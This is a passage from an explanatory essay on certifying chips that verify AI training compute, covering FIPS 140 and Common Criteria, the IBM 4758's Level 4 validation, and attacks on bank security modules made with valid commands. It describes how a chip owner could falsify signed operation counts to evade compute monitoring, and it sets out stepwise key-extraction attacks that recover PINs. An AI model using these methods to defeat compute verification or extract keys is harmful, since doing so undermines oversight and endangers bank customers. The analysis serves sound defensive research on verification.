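# Certifying hardware that verifies AI training compute: the device and its interface

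## What a compute-verification mechanism must prove, and what a certificate says

Compute verification means checking claims about how an AI developer uses its computing hardware, such as how many chips ran, for how long, on what sort of job, and how much arithmetic went into training a given model. Governments and researchers have proposed that the chips themselves do part of the reporting. These reports are useful only if people who distrust the chips' owner can believe them. One proposed way to make them credible is security certification, in which an independent laboratory examines a device against a published standard. Banks and government agencies have bought cryptographic equipment on that basis for decades. How well the same approach would work for AI chips depends on what the laboratory examines.

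### Why count operations at all

Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, chips are physical objects that only one company can hold at a time. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that the supply chain runs through very few firms: Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds some of the machines used to make them. High-end AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

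The amount of training compute also roughly tracks what a model can do. Developers of the largest models increased their training compute more than fourfold a year over the decade before O'Gara and colleagues wrote. Governments have used training compute as a threshold for regulation. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Compute is a crude measure of danger, however. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points out that a verifier can correctly establish that a model took fewer than X operations even if X was the wrong limit to choose.

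A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function, built into or anchored in AI hardware, that reports on or limits how the hardware is used. The hardware can be the AI chip or a nearby network card or switch. O'Gara and colleagues also count firmware updates that need no new silicon because they use features many chips already have, such as secure boot, which stops a chip from starting up with unauthorised firmware. The mechanisms they describe include counting compute, identifying which chips belong to a cluster, locating chips, and offline licences (signed messages without which a chip slows down or stops).

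The simplest example is a chip that signs a count of the operations it has performed. A meter on the chip counts operations, or a stand-in for them such as clock cycles. The chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys, shares the public key before counting starts, and keeps the private key secret. When a report is due, the chip signs the meter's reading with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the reading came from that chip and that nobody altered it in transit.

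The verifier has to add up the reports from all the chips in a training run, because each chip performs only a small fraction of the operations. Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real training (a round figure, for illustration). Then 100,000 chips take about 29 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, and each chip's final count is about 10^21, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. If the owner hands over only 70,000 of the reports, the total comes to 7 × 10^25, and the run appears to fall under the threshold even though every signature is valid.

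Baker and colleagues say a verifier has to establish that the declared uses of compute are accurate and that there are no undeclared uses, either in data centres the verifier knows about or in hidden ones. Signed counts help verify declared uses but do little to detect chips that never report. To find those chips, Baker and colleagues also look to other sources of evidence, including whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error of any approach they consider, but that these features face unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges.

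### An owner with a reason to cheat

In ordinary computer security, the owner of a machine and the people who protect it want the same thing. A bank that buys a device to keep its keys from thieves has no reason to attack that device.

O'Gara and colleagues observe that much of the past work on chip security tried to protect users from attackers, whereas in compute reporting the users may be the attackers. The chip's owner keeps it in his own building, controls its power supply, has years to study it, and may gain a great deal if the reported compute is wrong.

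*Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005), a survey of tamper-resistant hardware, describes two precedents. Pirates reverse-engineered pay-TV smartcards to forge them, and in vending machines for prepaid electricity, a protected counter stops sales once the operator has used up his credit. The survey also notes that when a device's owner has an incentive to protect its secrets, a buyer may get by with cheaper hardware, or even ignore physical attacks completely. A government that wants honest reports from a rival's data centre can't rely on the rival to protect the device's secrets, so it must pay for hardware that resists physical attack.

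AI developers have reason to distrust inspectors too, because they keep valuable models on these chips, and a channel that carries a count to an inspector might also carry other information. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed with a backdoor so that officials with legal authority could listen to voice messages. It never caught on, partly because of worries about privacy. A certificate for a reporting chip would therefore need to assure the verifier that the count is right and the owner that the chip reveals nothing else.

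How hard the owner will try makes a large difference to what the verifier needs. O'Gara and colleagues take three settings from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues (2024):

- In a *minimally adversarial* context, attackers do not spend much and are very averse to discovery.
- In a *covertly adversarial* context, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid detection.
- In an *openly adversarial* context, they will spend very significant resources and do not care who finds out.

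A cloud company with a reputation to lose might fall into the minimal category. A state that has signed a treaty and intends to evade it is a covert adversary, and it becomes an open one if it later withdraws from the treaty while the chips are still in its data centres. Those chips would then have to resist a much stronger adversary than their designers may have planned for.

The vocabulary of physical protection fits these settings fairly well. *Tamper-evident* hardware does not prevent an attack, but it lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that one has happened, which helps only against an owner who fears discovery. *Tamper-resistant* hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not all the relevant ones. *Tamper-responding* hardware reacts when it detects interference, for example by deleting its keys when somebody opens the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues call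 this "tamper-respondent" and reserve *tamper-proof* for protection that no relevant attacker can defeat, though they concede that a perfect guarantee of this may be hard to get.

All of these terms are about physical interference, and an owner may have an easier way.

### The safe and the clerk

Imagine a safe that nobody can drill, with a clerk inside who keeps a ledger of customers' balances. His one rule is never to tell anyone a balance, but he answers every other question that comes through the slot. Someone asks whether a certain customer has at least 512 pounds. The clerk says no, so the caller asks whether she has at least 256. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions are enough to pick out one value among 1,024. The caller now knows the balance, though the clerk believes he has kept his rule. Thicker steel would not have helped, because the caller never had to break into the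 safe.

*Device assurance* is evidence that a device resists tampering, runs the intended code and implements its cryptography correctly. *Interface assurance* is evidence that no sequence of permitted commands can break the policy the device is meant to enforce. The *interface* here means the full set of commands a device accepts from outside and the answers it returns. Anderson and colleagues call it a security API (application programming interface). An API attack sends a device only valid commands, but in an order or with inputs its designers did not foresee.

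Anderson and colleagues sort attacks by the access they require. An attacker can probe the chip's wiring, disturb a transistor with a laser without touching the circuit, measure the chip's power draw from nearby, or work remotely through the device's normal inputs and outputs. Spending more on a better device can greatly reduce, and perhaps eliminate, the attacks that require physical access, but many remote attacks do not depend on the quality of the hardware.

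Suppose the chip counts operations and accepts two commands, one that opens a new job and resets the count to zero, and another that signs the current count. Both are reasonable, since an operator runs many jobs and wants a separate record for each. But an owner who wants to hide a month of training can save the model every hour, open a new job, and continue training. At the end, he can submit one hour's report as the record of the whole run and discard the other 700 or so. He can do this with an accurate meter, without extracting the private key or opening the enclosure.

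A designer can fix this flaw, for example by numbering the reports in sequence and keeping a running total that no command can reset. Someone then has to look for the next flaw, which may take five commands to exploit instead of two.

If a chip will sign whatever its host computer passes to it, the owner doesn't need to steal the key, because he can already use it as he likes. Anderson and colleagues make this point about a server that hackers have taken over, where the device still holds the keys but nobody effectively controls their use any longer. Designers of security APIs therefore usually assume that the host computer belongs to the opponent. For an AI chip this assumption is correct, because the opponent is the owner, who bought the host computer.

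API attacks probably suit a covert adversary best, because they break no seal and set off no alarm. An inspector who examines the enclosure will find no sign of them.

### What the laboratories examine

FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware, software or firmware that carries out cryptography. An independent accredited laboratory tests each module against a set of requirements, according to *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a page kept up to date by NIST, the US standards agency. A validation programme run jointly by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then reviews the laboratory's submission and validates the module. The programme has validated more than 5,000 modules, of which over 1,000 are currently active.

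The standard has four levels. In outline they require the following:

| Level | Physical protection | Control over who gives commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components; pure software can qualify | None required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | The operator proves a role, such as administrator |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and deletion of keys when someone opens it | The operator proves an individual identity |
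| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, deletion of keys, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | As Level 3, with more than one proof of identity under FIPS 140-3 |

Products validated at the highest and lowest FIPS levels differ greatly, though both can be described as "FIPS-validated". IBM's 4758, a secure coprocessor behind a tamper-sensing mesh, was the first device to reach Level 4, the highest. NIST's certificate 5581 covers a software library for the Go programming language at Level 1, the lowest. That certificate lists physical security as "N/A" and carries a caveat that there is no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside.

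The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 (Federal Register notice, 2019). The requirements cover eleven areas: module specification; interfaces; roles, services and authentication; software and firmware security; operating environment; physical security; non-invasive security; management of keys and other sensitive values; self-tests; life-cycle assurance; and mitigation of other attacks.

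Under the interface requirements, the vendor must identify every port and logical path into and out of the module, and keep data, control signals and status signals on separate paths. Data output must stop while the module tests itself or is in an error state. The requirements on roles and services add a list of commands and who may give them. The laboratory can therefore confirm that queries and answers travel on separate paths and that only authorized users can submit queries, but it does not have to determine whether the answers to several permitted queries could together reveal confidential information.

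A FIPS 140-3 examination does not cover the application that calls the module, the access control around it or the key-management policy, according to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an unsigned article on a technical blog. Laboratories do check algorithms, self-tests and the handling of keys, so Anderson and colleagues were too harsh when they complained in 2005 that FIPS looks only at the hardware's tamper resistance. Their complaint still holds for the command set, however, under the current version of the standard.

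The *certification boundary* is the line around what the laboratory examined. If the boundary on a chip that counts operations encloses only the small security module that holds the signing key, it leaves out the meter and the wiring that carries the meter's readings to the module. The certificate would then support the claim that the signature is sound, but not that the signed operation count is correct.

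Validation also covers only one firmware version in one configuration. 808bits cites a sales engineer at a large vendor who said that over 90 percent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled security modules run them with FIPS mode switched off, though this is only one person's estimate. A bank that did this would be making a choice about its own risk, but the owner of an AI chip is the party the verifier is worried about. The chip would therefore have to report its own configuration in a form the owner cannot fake.

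NIST's schedule let agencies use modules with active FIPS 140-2 certificates in new systems through 21 September 2026, after which the certificates would move to a Historical List. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported the change that day. The modules still work, but Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that federal agencies should not include them in new procurements. A standard for AI chips that borrows from FIPS would now have to start from FIPS 140-3.

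Under Common Criteria, the international scheme, the vendor states a product's security claims in a document called the *security target*, whereas FIPS 140 has a fixed list of requirements. The security target often follows a *protection profile*, a template for a type of product such as smartcards. An accredited laboratory evaluates a defined product, in a defined configuration, against the vendor's claims. In Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026), Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, says that "meets the criteria" therefore means that the product meets the criteria the vendor claimed, within the scope the security target defines.

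Her example is a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that the network interface was trusted, so probably nobody tested the interface. An AI chip's security target could similarly assume a trustworthy host computer. The certificate would then be genuine, but the evaluation would not have covered an adversary who controls the host.

In principle this flexibility could also help, because a security target could claim that no sequence of commands produces a false count, and the laboratory would then have to evaluate that claim. But someone has to know how to write and test such a claim, and Anderson and colleagues said in 2005 that they had not yet seen a convincing protection profile for a security API.

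Vulnerabilities found after certification can undermine any certificate. Bakhtina's team found in 2024 that about six in ten of the vulnerabilities they could match to certified products, excluding smartcards, became known after the certification date. A certificate also depends on trust in its issuer. US and Canadian agencies back FIPS 140, and a Chinese inspector would have no obvious reason to trust their assessment of an American chip. The same applies to an American inspector relying on a Chinese laboratory. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges for on-chip verification.

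### The proposal for AI hardware

O'Gara and colleagues discuss certification briefly in two places. To counter physical tampering, they suggest layered defences, fewer components to defend, and formal verification (mathematical proof of how software behaves) for the most critical parts. They add that routine audits against "FIPS-inspired standards tailored to AI hardware" could give governments and operators additional reassurance, and say that all of these ideas need extensive research. In discussing enclosures, they write that standards similar to FIPS 140 Levels 3 and 4 could have extensions for side-channel protection and for requirements specific to high-performance hardware.

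The extensions address difficulties such as side channels, which are physical traces, like power consumption or timing, from which an attacker can work out a secret. An owner who has the chip in his possession can measure these traces for as long as he likes. FIPS 140-3 already partly addresses this problem. Encryption Consulting lists tests against non-invasive attacks at the higher security levels among the changes from FIPS 140-2.

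The performance requirements look harder. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smartcards and microcontrollers, but an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed enclosure has to release that heat while keeping probes out. False alarms are another worry. If each chip's enclosure wrongly detected an intruder once in ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 false alarms a day, and each could make a chip delete its own keys.

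All of this would add to device assurance. O'Gara and colleagues are aware that attackers may also use the chip's commands. They mention an attacker who targets chips that accept a cap on the size of their cluster, broadcasting instructions to raise the cap beyond what the authorised parties intended. But they don't mention the command set in either of their passages on FIPS-like standards. Suppose an AI chip passed an audit at the highest level of such a standard, with both extensions in place. Would the verifier have good grounds to believe that the owner cannot obtain a validly signed count that is too low by sending only commands the chip is meant to accept?

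## The IBM 4758 and its Level 4 certificate

The IBM 4758 can help answer that question because it was the first device to reach Level 4 and its builders wrote down what the laboratory asked of them. It is a secure coprocessor, a computer that keeps data secret from its host machine and that machine's owner. IBM introduced it in August 1997 as a card for the PCI slot of an ordinary server, and banks used it to protect their cryptographic keys.

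### A sealed computer

The first model had a 486 processor running at 66 MHz, much like a desktop PC of the early 1990s, plus chips for encryption and a hardware source of random numbers. IBM's *Security Policy* (1998), the public document behind the card's certification, describes a membrane that surrounds these parts and whose electrical properties change when anything penetrates it. Always-active circuits detect the change and short the power supply of the battery-backed memory to ground, which erases the keys there almost at once. Radiation and abnormal temperatures or voltages trigger the same response.

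The erasure does not involve software, which would have been too slow, according to Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001) in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*. It also leaves out the card's flash memory, because no circuit can guarantee enough power to wipe flash during a break-in. The designers instead had software encrypt any sensitive data in flash under a key kept in the battery-backed memory. Opening the card erases that key, so an attacker who reads the flash cannot decrypt the data.

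The sealed package also trapped heat, which limited how fast the components inside could run, even with a 486.

### Four layers of software

IBM wanted other companies to be able to write programs for the card without IBM ever seeing them. The designers divided the software into four layers, which run in order after the card starts up.

| Layer | Contents | Who wrote it | Who authorises new code |
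|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic self-test and Miniboot 0, in permanent memory | IBM | Nobody, since the code is permanent |
| 1 | Further self-tests and Miniboot 1, in flash | IBM | IBM |
| 2 | Operating system, such as IBM's CP/Q++ | IBM or another company | An "officer" whom IBM appoints |
| 3 | Application, such as IBM's banking software | IBM or another company | An officer whom the Layer 2 officer appoints |

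Miniboot controls what code goes into the upper layers. Each layer's officer holds a signing key, and Miniboot normally accepts new code for a layer only if that officer has signed it. The officer may be on another continent.

The companies behind the different layers might not trust one another, so the designers added a hardware lock. A separate small processor keeps a counter that starts at zero when the card resets. The counter goes up before one layer hands control to the next, and each increase blocks access to memory belonging to earlier layers. Only a reset can lower the counter, and a reset also forces the main processor back to the permanent code in Layer 0. By the time an application runs, the lock prevents it from reading Miniboot's keys or overwriting Miniboot's code.

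The first application was IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), a set of commands that a host computer sends to the card to use the keys inside it. Dyer and colleagues write that the CCA product group gave the researchers the money and authority to build the 4758, on condition that it could become the next CCA product. So everybody involved knew from the start which program the card would have to run.

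### What Level 4 demanded

The IBM 4758 received its Level 4 validation in November 1998 under FIPS 140-1, the version of the standard then in force. In *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999) explain that they aimed for Level 4 because they thought the lower levels too weak against an adversary with direct access to the device.

The laboratory, InfoGard, had no fixed list of physical tests. It could try any attack it could think of, and the card had to resist all of them. Taken literally, the standard required the card to detect a hole of any size, a requirement nobody can meet or test. The team, the laboratory and NIST therefore negotiated a specification based on the best penetration technology of the day. Smith and colleagues later urged NIST to include a fixed maximum size for an undetected hole in the next version of the standard.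 A government relying on a Level 4 device in a rival's data centre would want to know that size, and whether the rival can drill smaller holes than the laboratory could.

The card also had to erase its secrets under any conditions an attacker might create. Cutting the power isn't always enough, because under some conditions memory "imprints" and keeps its contents without power. The standard allowed a vendor either to test the device exhaustively across environmental conditions or to build in circuits that detect dangerous ones. The team chose the circuits, and thought exhaustive testing would probably be impractical for any device with more than one complex component.

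For the software, the team had to produce a *finite state machine*, a model that lists a system's possible states and what moves it from one to another. In practice, the evaluators expected something close to a flowchart, with tables of the transitions and matching notes in the source code. But a flowchart can hide a lot of complexity. Smith and colleagues point out that one with 100 states might describe a system with 100 possible memory configurations, or 2^100, or more.

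Then came the formal proof, which had three parts:

- a mathematical model of how the system behaves
- a precise statement of the conditions that count as secure
- a proof that those conditions stay true whatever the modelled system does

Although the standard would have accepted a proof by hand, Smith and colleagues used a mechanical theorem prover called ACL2 because they worried that people would overlook flaws in a system that already looked right to its designers. They had planned to go straight from flowchart to model to proof, but revised all three repeatedly. To prove that the card stayed secure through a power cut or a tamper alarm, for instance, they had to add those hardware events to a model meant to describe the software. They eventually completed the proof, and in the process found many checks that the code did not need.

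The full documentation came to nearly 1,000 pages. The formal validation covered the software that starts and configures the card, which has a 486 processor. Smith and colleagues write that this validation alone exceeded two PhD theses in length and complexity.

### What the proof was about

The proof covered Miniboot. The team assumed that any rewritable layer might be faulty or malicious, that commands might come from impostors, and that the power could fail at any moment. IBM set four goals under those assumptions. Miniboot must not run code that depends on failed hardware. A program must not be able to read or change the secrets of the layers beneath it. In an attack or failure, the card must destroy a layer's secrets before an adversary can reach them. An officer with the right authority must be responsible for any change to a layer's software other than a breakdown.

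Miniboot takes commands from outsiders, and the team proved, within their model, that no sequence of those commands would violate the goals. This is a high standard of interface assurance, so Level 4 of FIPS 140-1 required much more than physical protection.

The designers had also made Miniboot's interface unusually easy to reason about. It has four queries and 13 commands, counting the "continue" command separately for each half of Miniboot. Each half answers any number of queries and then exactly one command. After any command except "continue", Miniboot halts, and somebody has to reset the card before it does anything else. IBM explains that always halting made it easier to be sure that checks and clean-up happened in a known order. A banking application can't force a reset after each request, because it has to answer one after another.

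The proof has limits even for Miniboot. It concerns a model, and the link from the model to the actual code depends on the flowcharts and on people reading them correctly. The laboratory made a free-form attack on the hardware, but Smith and colleagues noticed that FIPS 140-1 had no equivalent for software. A vendor did not have to show that the module could withstand deliberately malformed input. The team had its own penetration testers and submitted an analysis anyway, and the team suggested that the highest level of FIPS 140-2 might require resistance to a free-form software attack.

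Smith and colleagues also made the broader complaint that FIPS 140-1 was written for devices that perform cryptography, where the main thing to protect is the secrecy of keys. They wanted the standard to cover devices with other purposes, such as one that maintains a monetary balance and changes it only under the right conditions. A meter that counts an AI chip's operations is similar, because its count has to be correct but doesn't need to be secret.

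The certificate covers no software beyond Miniboot. According to IBM, the validation "addresses only the hardware, and Layer 0 and Layer 1 of the software", and the module's name on NIST's *Certificate #35* ends with "(Miniboot Layers 0 and 1)". IBM writes that once Miniboot has started Layer 2, it "goes away forever (until the next boot)". The software that the laboratory examined is therefore not running while the card does the work a bank bought it for. The membrane and the hardware lock remain active, but uncertified code handles the commands.

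IBM disclosed this in the same document, which states that the card needs Layer 2, and usually Layer 3, "to actually do something", and that both must have their own FIPS validation for the card to operate as a compliant module after start-up. The card's overall rating can be no higher than the rating of those layers.

### Certifying the platform first

IBM had sensible reasons for drawing the boundary where it did. The manufacturer of a general-purpose device cannot certify programs that other companies have yet to write. FIPS 140-1 also allowed *delta validation*, in which a vendor who adds something to a validated module returns to the same laboratory and does not repeat the earlier tests. A company with a postal meter to certify could document its own software and rely on IBM's work for the rest. Because the overall rating is the lowest of the ratings on the individual criteria, a Level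 4 platform let developers aim for any level. Smith and colleagues wrote that one measure of their success would be how many later applications were validated on top of the card.

IBM itself then had the card certified with its operating system, CP/Q++, loaded. IBM's *Security Policy* (2000) for CP/Q++ gives the aim as doing this work once so that each developer would not have to do it separately. Certificate 121, dated 15 November 2000 in Cryptsoft's copy of the listing, covers the original card with CP/Q++ at overall Level 3, with physical security and self-tests at Level 4.

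The mesh was no weaker than before, but IBM explains that CP/Q++ met only Level 3 for software security and lacked "only a few of the formal model tasks" needed for Level 4. The missing evidence was therefore part of the mathematical argument about what the software does, which is the part of Level 4 most relevant to attacks through valid commands. A buyer could not have learned of that gap from the "Physical Security: Level 4" entry on the certificate. A certificate for a later version of CP/Q++, which Cryptsoft dates to September 2003, has the same split.

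CP/Q++ was harder to certify than Miniboot. Its policy lists about 30 calls that an application can make, for functions such as encryption, storage and random numbers, and it also relies on applications to follow rules. IBM acknowledges that a malicious task inside the card might be able to forge a request and add it to a queue. The rule covering this reads: "The Layer 3 program will not do that." The operating system was therefore certified on the assumption that the application would not be hostile, although Miniboot's designers had assumed that it might be.

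IBM also specified that a card with CP/Q++ runs in validated mode only if the application on top has passed validation too. The officer who loads an application is supposed to check this.

None of the FIPS certificates for this family of cards covers CCA, though some other scheme may have examined it. IBM's policy for the 4764, the 4758's successor, lists six certificates for the two product lines between 1998 and 2007 (IBM, 2007). All six cover the hardware and Miniboot, and two also cover CP/Q++, the next layer. A bank running CCA on a 4758 had a card with a Level 4 certificate but, by IBM's own rules, was not operating a validated module.

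FIPS allows a vendor to include the application. NIST's *Certificate #4558*, for a much later IBM card, is at Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, and the module's name includes its application, Enterprise PKCS#11. Delta validation makes the final step optional. A treaty that accepted chips based on a platform certificate would have to require the final step, because the chips' owner has no reason to take it voluntarily.

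### How the card proves what it is running

A remote user of a 4758 needs to know that the device is genuine and which program it is running. The designers called the method for proving this *outbound authentication*. The original 4758 could authenticate only Miniboot this way. The Model 2, which IBM introduced in 2000, could also authenticate the operating system and the application. Later hardware, including Nvidia's AI chips, does much the same under the name of attestation.

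It works through a chain of signed certificates:

1. In the factory, the card generates a pair of keys. IBM signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to this untampered card with this version of Miniboot.
2. When a new version of Miniboot 1 replaces an old one, the old version generates keys for its successor, signs a certificate naming it, and destroys its own private key.
3. Whenever the application or the operating system changes, Miniboot destroys the operating system's old authentication key, generates a new pair and certifies it for that exact combination of software.
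4. The operating system generates keys for the application on request and certifies them in turn.

The remote party follows the chain back to IBM and decides whether it trusts each piece of software along the way.

Smith explains in *Outbound Authentication for Programmable Secure Coprocessors* (2002) why the card changes keys rather than keeping one permanent key. Suppose version 1 of an application has a flaw and version 2 fixes it. If both use the same key, nobody outside the card can distinguish a corrupted copy of version 1 from version 2.

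Smith formalizes this in a small theorem. Let D(E) be the set containing a program E and every program on the card that could ever read or change E's secrets or rewrite its code. Let T be the set of programs that the verifier trusts. A scheme is *consistent* if the verifier accepts E's key only when everything in D(E) is in T, and *complete* if the verifier accepts the key whenever that condition holds. Smith proves that if a scheme is consistent and complete for every possible T, then two histories of the card that give E different sets D(E) must produce different certificate chains.

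To prove this, suppose the chains were the same in both histories. Since the two sets differ, at least one contains a program that the other lacks. Take a verifier who trusts everything in the other set but not that program. He sees identical chains, so he must decide the same way both times. If he accepts, then in one history he has trusted a key that a program he distrusts could have used, and if he refuses, then in the other he has rejected a key he should have accepted. So any change that matters to a verifier's trust will show in the card's chain, provided the hardware and Miniboot work as intended.

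The 4758 can protect keys from the card's own operator, which is the case that matters for AI chips. RPOW, a system of reusable digital tokens, ran on a 4758. Its developer built it with free IBM tools whose application-signing keys were public, so anyone could load a new application onto the card. According to the security notes that the Nakamoto Institute hosts, a straightforward design would have let the card's owner take the token-signing keys this way. RPOW instead used a type of outbound authentication key that does not survive a reload.

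### "Gave away its key"

According to IBM's policy for the Model 2 (IBM, 2000), if somebody uses a private key that Miniboot certified as belonging to a particular application on a particular untampered card, a verifier may conclude that either that application on that card is using the key or the application "gave away its key". IBM repeats the proviso in its 2007 policy for the 4764.

The careful wording marks the limit of the platform's guarantee. Miniboot and the hardware can ensure that the key started out in the right place, but they can't stop an application from exporting it, whether through malice, a programming error or a series of legitimate requests that the application's author failed to think through. Smith's theorem has the same limit. The set D(E) contains only programs on the card, because the theorem assumes that good physical security keeps outsiders from observing or interfering.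 It excludes a person who sends commands through the card's normal interface, even if the responses let him work out a secret.

CP/Q++, the operating system in Layer 2, reduces this risk. Smith reports that it keeps the application's private keys and uses them on the application's behalf, so the application never handles them. If Layer 2 withstands attack, a verifier knows that the key was at least used within the right application on a real card. But IBM had not finished the formal work on the operating system for Level 4.

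A report can be false even if the key never leaves the card, and the proviso doesn't cover this problem. Suppose Layer 3 holds the flawed operation counter described earlier, and the owner uses its reset command to pass off one hour's report as a month of training. The certificates are in order, and the first half of IBM's statement is true because the named application on the untampered card did sign the report, but the number in the report is wrong. The date would be just as easy to falsify if the application lets its user set the time. The card has no secure clock, so the application can always change the time, which Smith lists among the team's regrets.

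A bank cares more about its own keys, which CCA holds for other purposes, than about the authentication key. The proviso doesn't cover the bank's keys. CCA could reveal all of them while keeping its authentication key secret, and it would still correctly prove that it was genuine CCA on an untampered card. Researchers soon found sequences of valid CCA commands that revealed these keys.

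## Bank security modules defeated by valid commands

A 4758 running CCA is a *hardware security module* (HSM), a secure coprocessor in which a bank stores and uses its cryptographic keys. The attacks on CCA grew out of attacks on simpler modules that banks had used since the 1980s.

### What a bank's module must guarantee

When IBM launched its 3614 cash machines in 1977, it computed each customer's PIN by encrypting the account number under a secret key, the *PIN derivation key*. A cash machine that holds this key can check a PIN without contacting the bank. But anyone who learns the key can compute the PIN for any account number.

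The danger grew when Visa connected the cash machines of different banks, because a dishonest programmer at one bank could then steal from the customers of another. Visa wanted every member bank to follow the rule that no single employee of any bank in the network should learn any customer's PIN (Bond and Anderson, 2001, *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*). The rule also protected the banks from customers who withdrew money and then blamed an insider.

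Each bank therefore had to install an approved module. The module prints new PINs on its own printer, returns only yes or no when it checks a PIN, and requires at least two people to set up an important key (*dual control*). The bank's mainframe, which the programmers can access, is never supposed to handle a PIN in readable form.

Early modules had too little protected memory for all of a bank's keys. They kept a few *master keys* inside and used them to encrypt the other keys, called *working keys*, which the bank stored on its mainframe. To use a working key, a programmer sent the encrypted key along with a command, and the module decrypted it internally. He couldn't read the key, but he could copy its encrypted form, keep it for years, and choose which command to send it with.

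To restrict that choice, the modules assign each working key a *key type*, a label that limits what the key may be used for, and encrypt each type under a different master key. If a programmer could use a PIN derivation key to encrypt ordinary data, he could submit an account number as the data and learn the PIN.

### A chain of 17 transactions

In the April 2000 talk *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, Anderson asked how anyone could be sure there wasn't "some chain of 17 transactions which will leak a clear key". A transaction here is one command and its answer. Researchers already had methods for checking protocols of three to five messages, but the Visa Security Module, one of the most widely used bank modules, accepted about 60 commands, and CCA accepts about 150. Miniboot, whose interface IBM had formally verified, has only 13. Even with 60 commands, there are about 10^30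 sequences of length 17, not counting the choice of inputs.

Anderson had seen a single bad command cause trouble in a module he designed. A bank wanted to give customers longer account numbers without changing their PINs, so it asked for a command that would take an old account number, a new one and a PIN, and return the difference between the old PIN and the new one. He supplied the command and warned the bank to remove it after the conversion, but the bank left it in place. About a year and a half later, one of the bank's programmers realised that if he entered his own account number and PIN with the managing director's account number, the command would return the difference between their PINs, and he could work out the managing director's PIN from that. He reported this to his boss.

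At least somebody knew in advance that this command was dangerous. Anderson's question was about commands that each look harmless.

### An all-zero key

Shortly after the talk, Anderson found a short sequence that answered his question for the Visa Security Module.

When a bank installs a new cash machine, the machine and the module need the same *terminal master key*, which protects the other keys the module sends to that machine. The module generates two random shares of this key and prints each in a sealed envelope. Two people each take one envelope to the machine and type in the share, so neither knows the complete key. The machine combines the shares using *exclusive-or* (XOR, written ⊕), which compares two bit strings and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.

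The module needs the same key, so it also returns each share, encrypted, to the mainframe and has a command to combine them. Below, KM is a master key, S1 and S2 are the shares, and E(KM, S1) means S1 encrypted under KM.

| Command | The programmer sends | The module returns |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a share | No key | E(KM, S1), and S1 on the printer |
| Generate a share | No key | E(KM, S2), and S2 on the printer |
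| Combine shares, as intended | E(KM, S1) and E(KM, S2) | E(KM, S1 ⊕ S2) |
| Combine shares, in the attack | E(KM, S1) and E(KM, S1) | E(KM, 0) |

Any string XORed with itself gives zeros, so the programmer can send the same share twice and know the resulting terminal master key without seeing either envelope.

He then uses a command designed to send the PIN derivation key to a cash machine so that the machine can check PINs while the network is down. He gives the module the encrypted PIN derivation key and E(KM, 0). The module returns the PIN derivation key encrypted under the all-zero key, and he decrypts it on his own computer. He can then compute any customer's PIN without the module.

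In Anderson's original version of the attack, the programmer encrypted every possible PIN under the zero key and had the module check them one at a time, which took about 5,000 attempts per account on average. After a colleague's discoveries made him look again, Anderson noticed that the module would reveal almost all of its interesting keys.

A module that rejected identical shares would block this sequence, but the Visa module could also compute a PIN without any special key.

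### One key type with two uses

The module treated terminal master keys and PIN derivation keys as the same type, presumably because both are secret and valuable. It had a separate type for *terminal communications keys*, which authenticate routine messages to cash machines. Because these are less sensitive, the module let a programmer enter one he had chosen, which it encrypted under a different master key, KM2. Another command re-encrypted a communications key under a terminal master key so it could be sent to a cash machine.

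Mike Bond, Anderson's colleague at Cambridge, found that these two commands were enough to obtain a PIN. Let A be a customer's account number and P the PIN derivation key.

| Command | The programmer sends | The module returns |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a communications key | A | E(KM2, A) |
| Send a communications key to a cash machine | E(KM2, A) and E(KM, P) | E(P, A) |

In the first step, the module treats the account number as a key. In the second, the programmer supplies the PIN derivation key where the module expects a terminal master key, and the module accepts it because the two keys have the same type. E(P, A) is the account number encrypted under the PIN derivation key, which is how the bank computes the PIN.

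Bond and Anderson say that a program found this attack by mapping every way of turning one type of key or data into another and then looking for bad combinations. A person checking the commands by hand might well miss it, since people tend to assume that encrypted data is safe to release, and in this case the encrypted data was the secret.

According to Anderson and colleagues, both flaws had gone unnoticed for over a decade. In each attack, the module carried out every command as its designers intended, and the attacker did not need to open the case or exploit a programming error.

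### Searching for any one of many keys

Most of these keys were for DES, the Data Encryption Standard, which uses a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56 possible keys. Finding a particular key by trial and error takes 2^55 attempts on average, or about 3.6 × 10^16. The modules' designers knew such a search was possible in principle but thought it too expensive.

However, an attacker doesn't need a particular key. Suppose he learns the value of any terminal master key. He can then ask the module to encrypt other valuable keys under that one, and decrypt the results himself. This allows him to search for many keys at once:

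1. He has the module generate 2^16 (65,536) keys of the right type. This takes between a few minutes and a few hours.
2. For each key he asks for a *check value*, the encryption of a fixed block such as all zeros. Banks use check values to catch typing mistakes.
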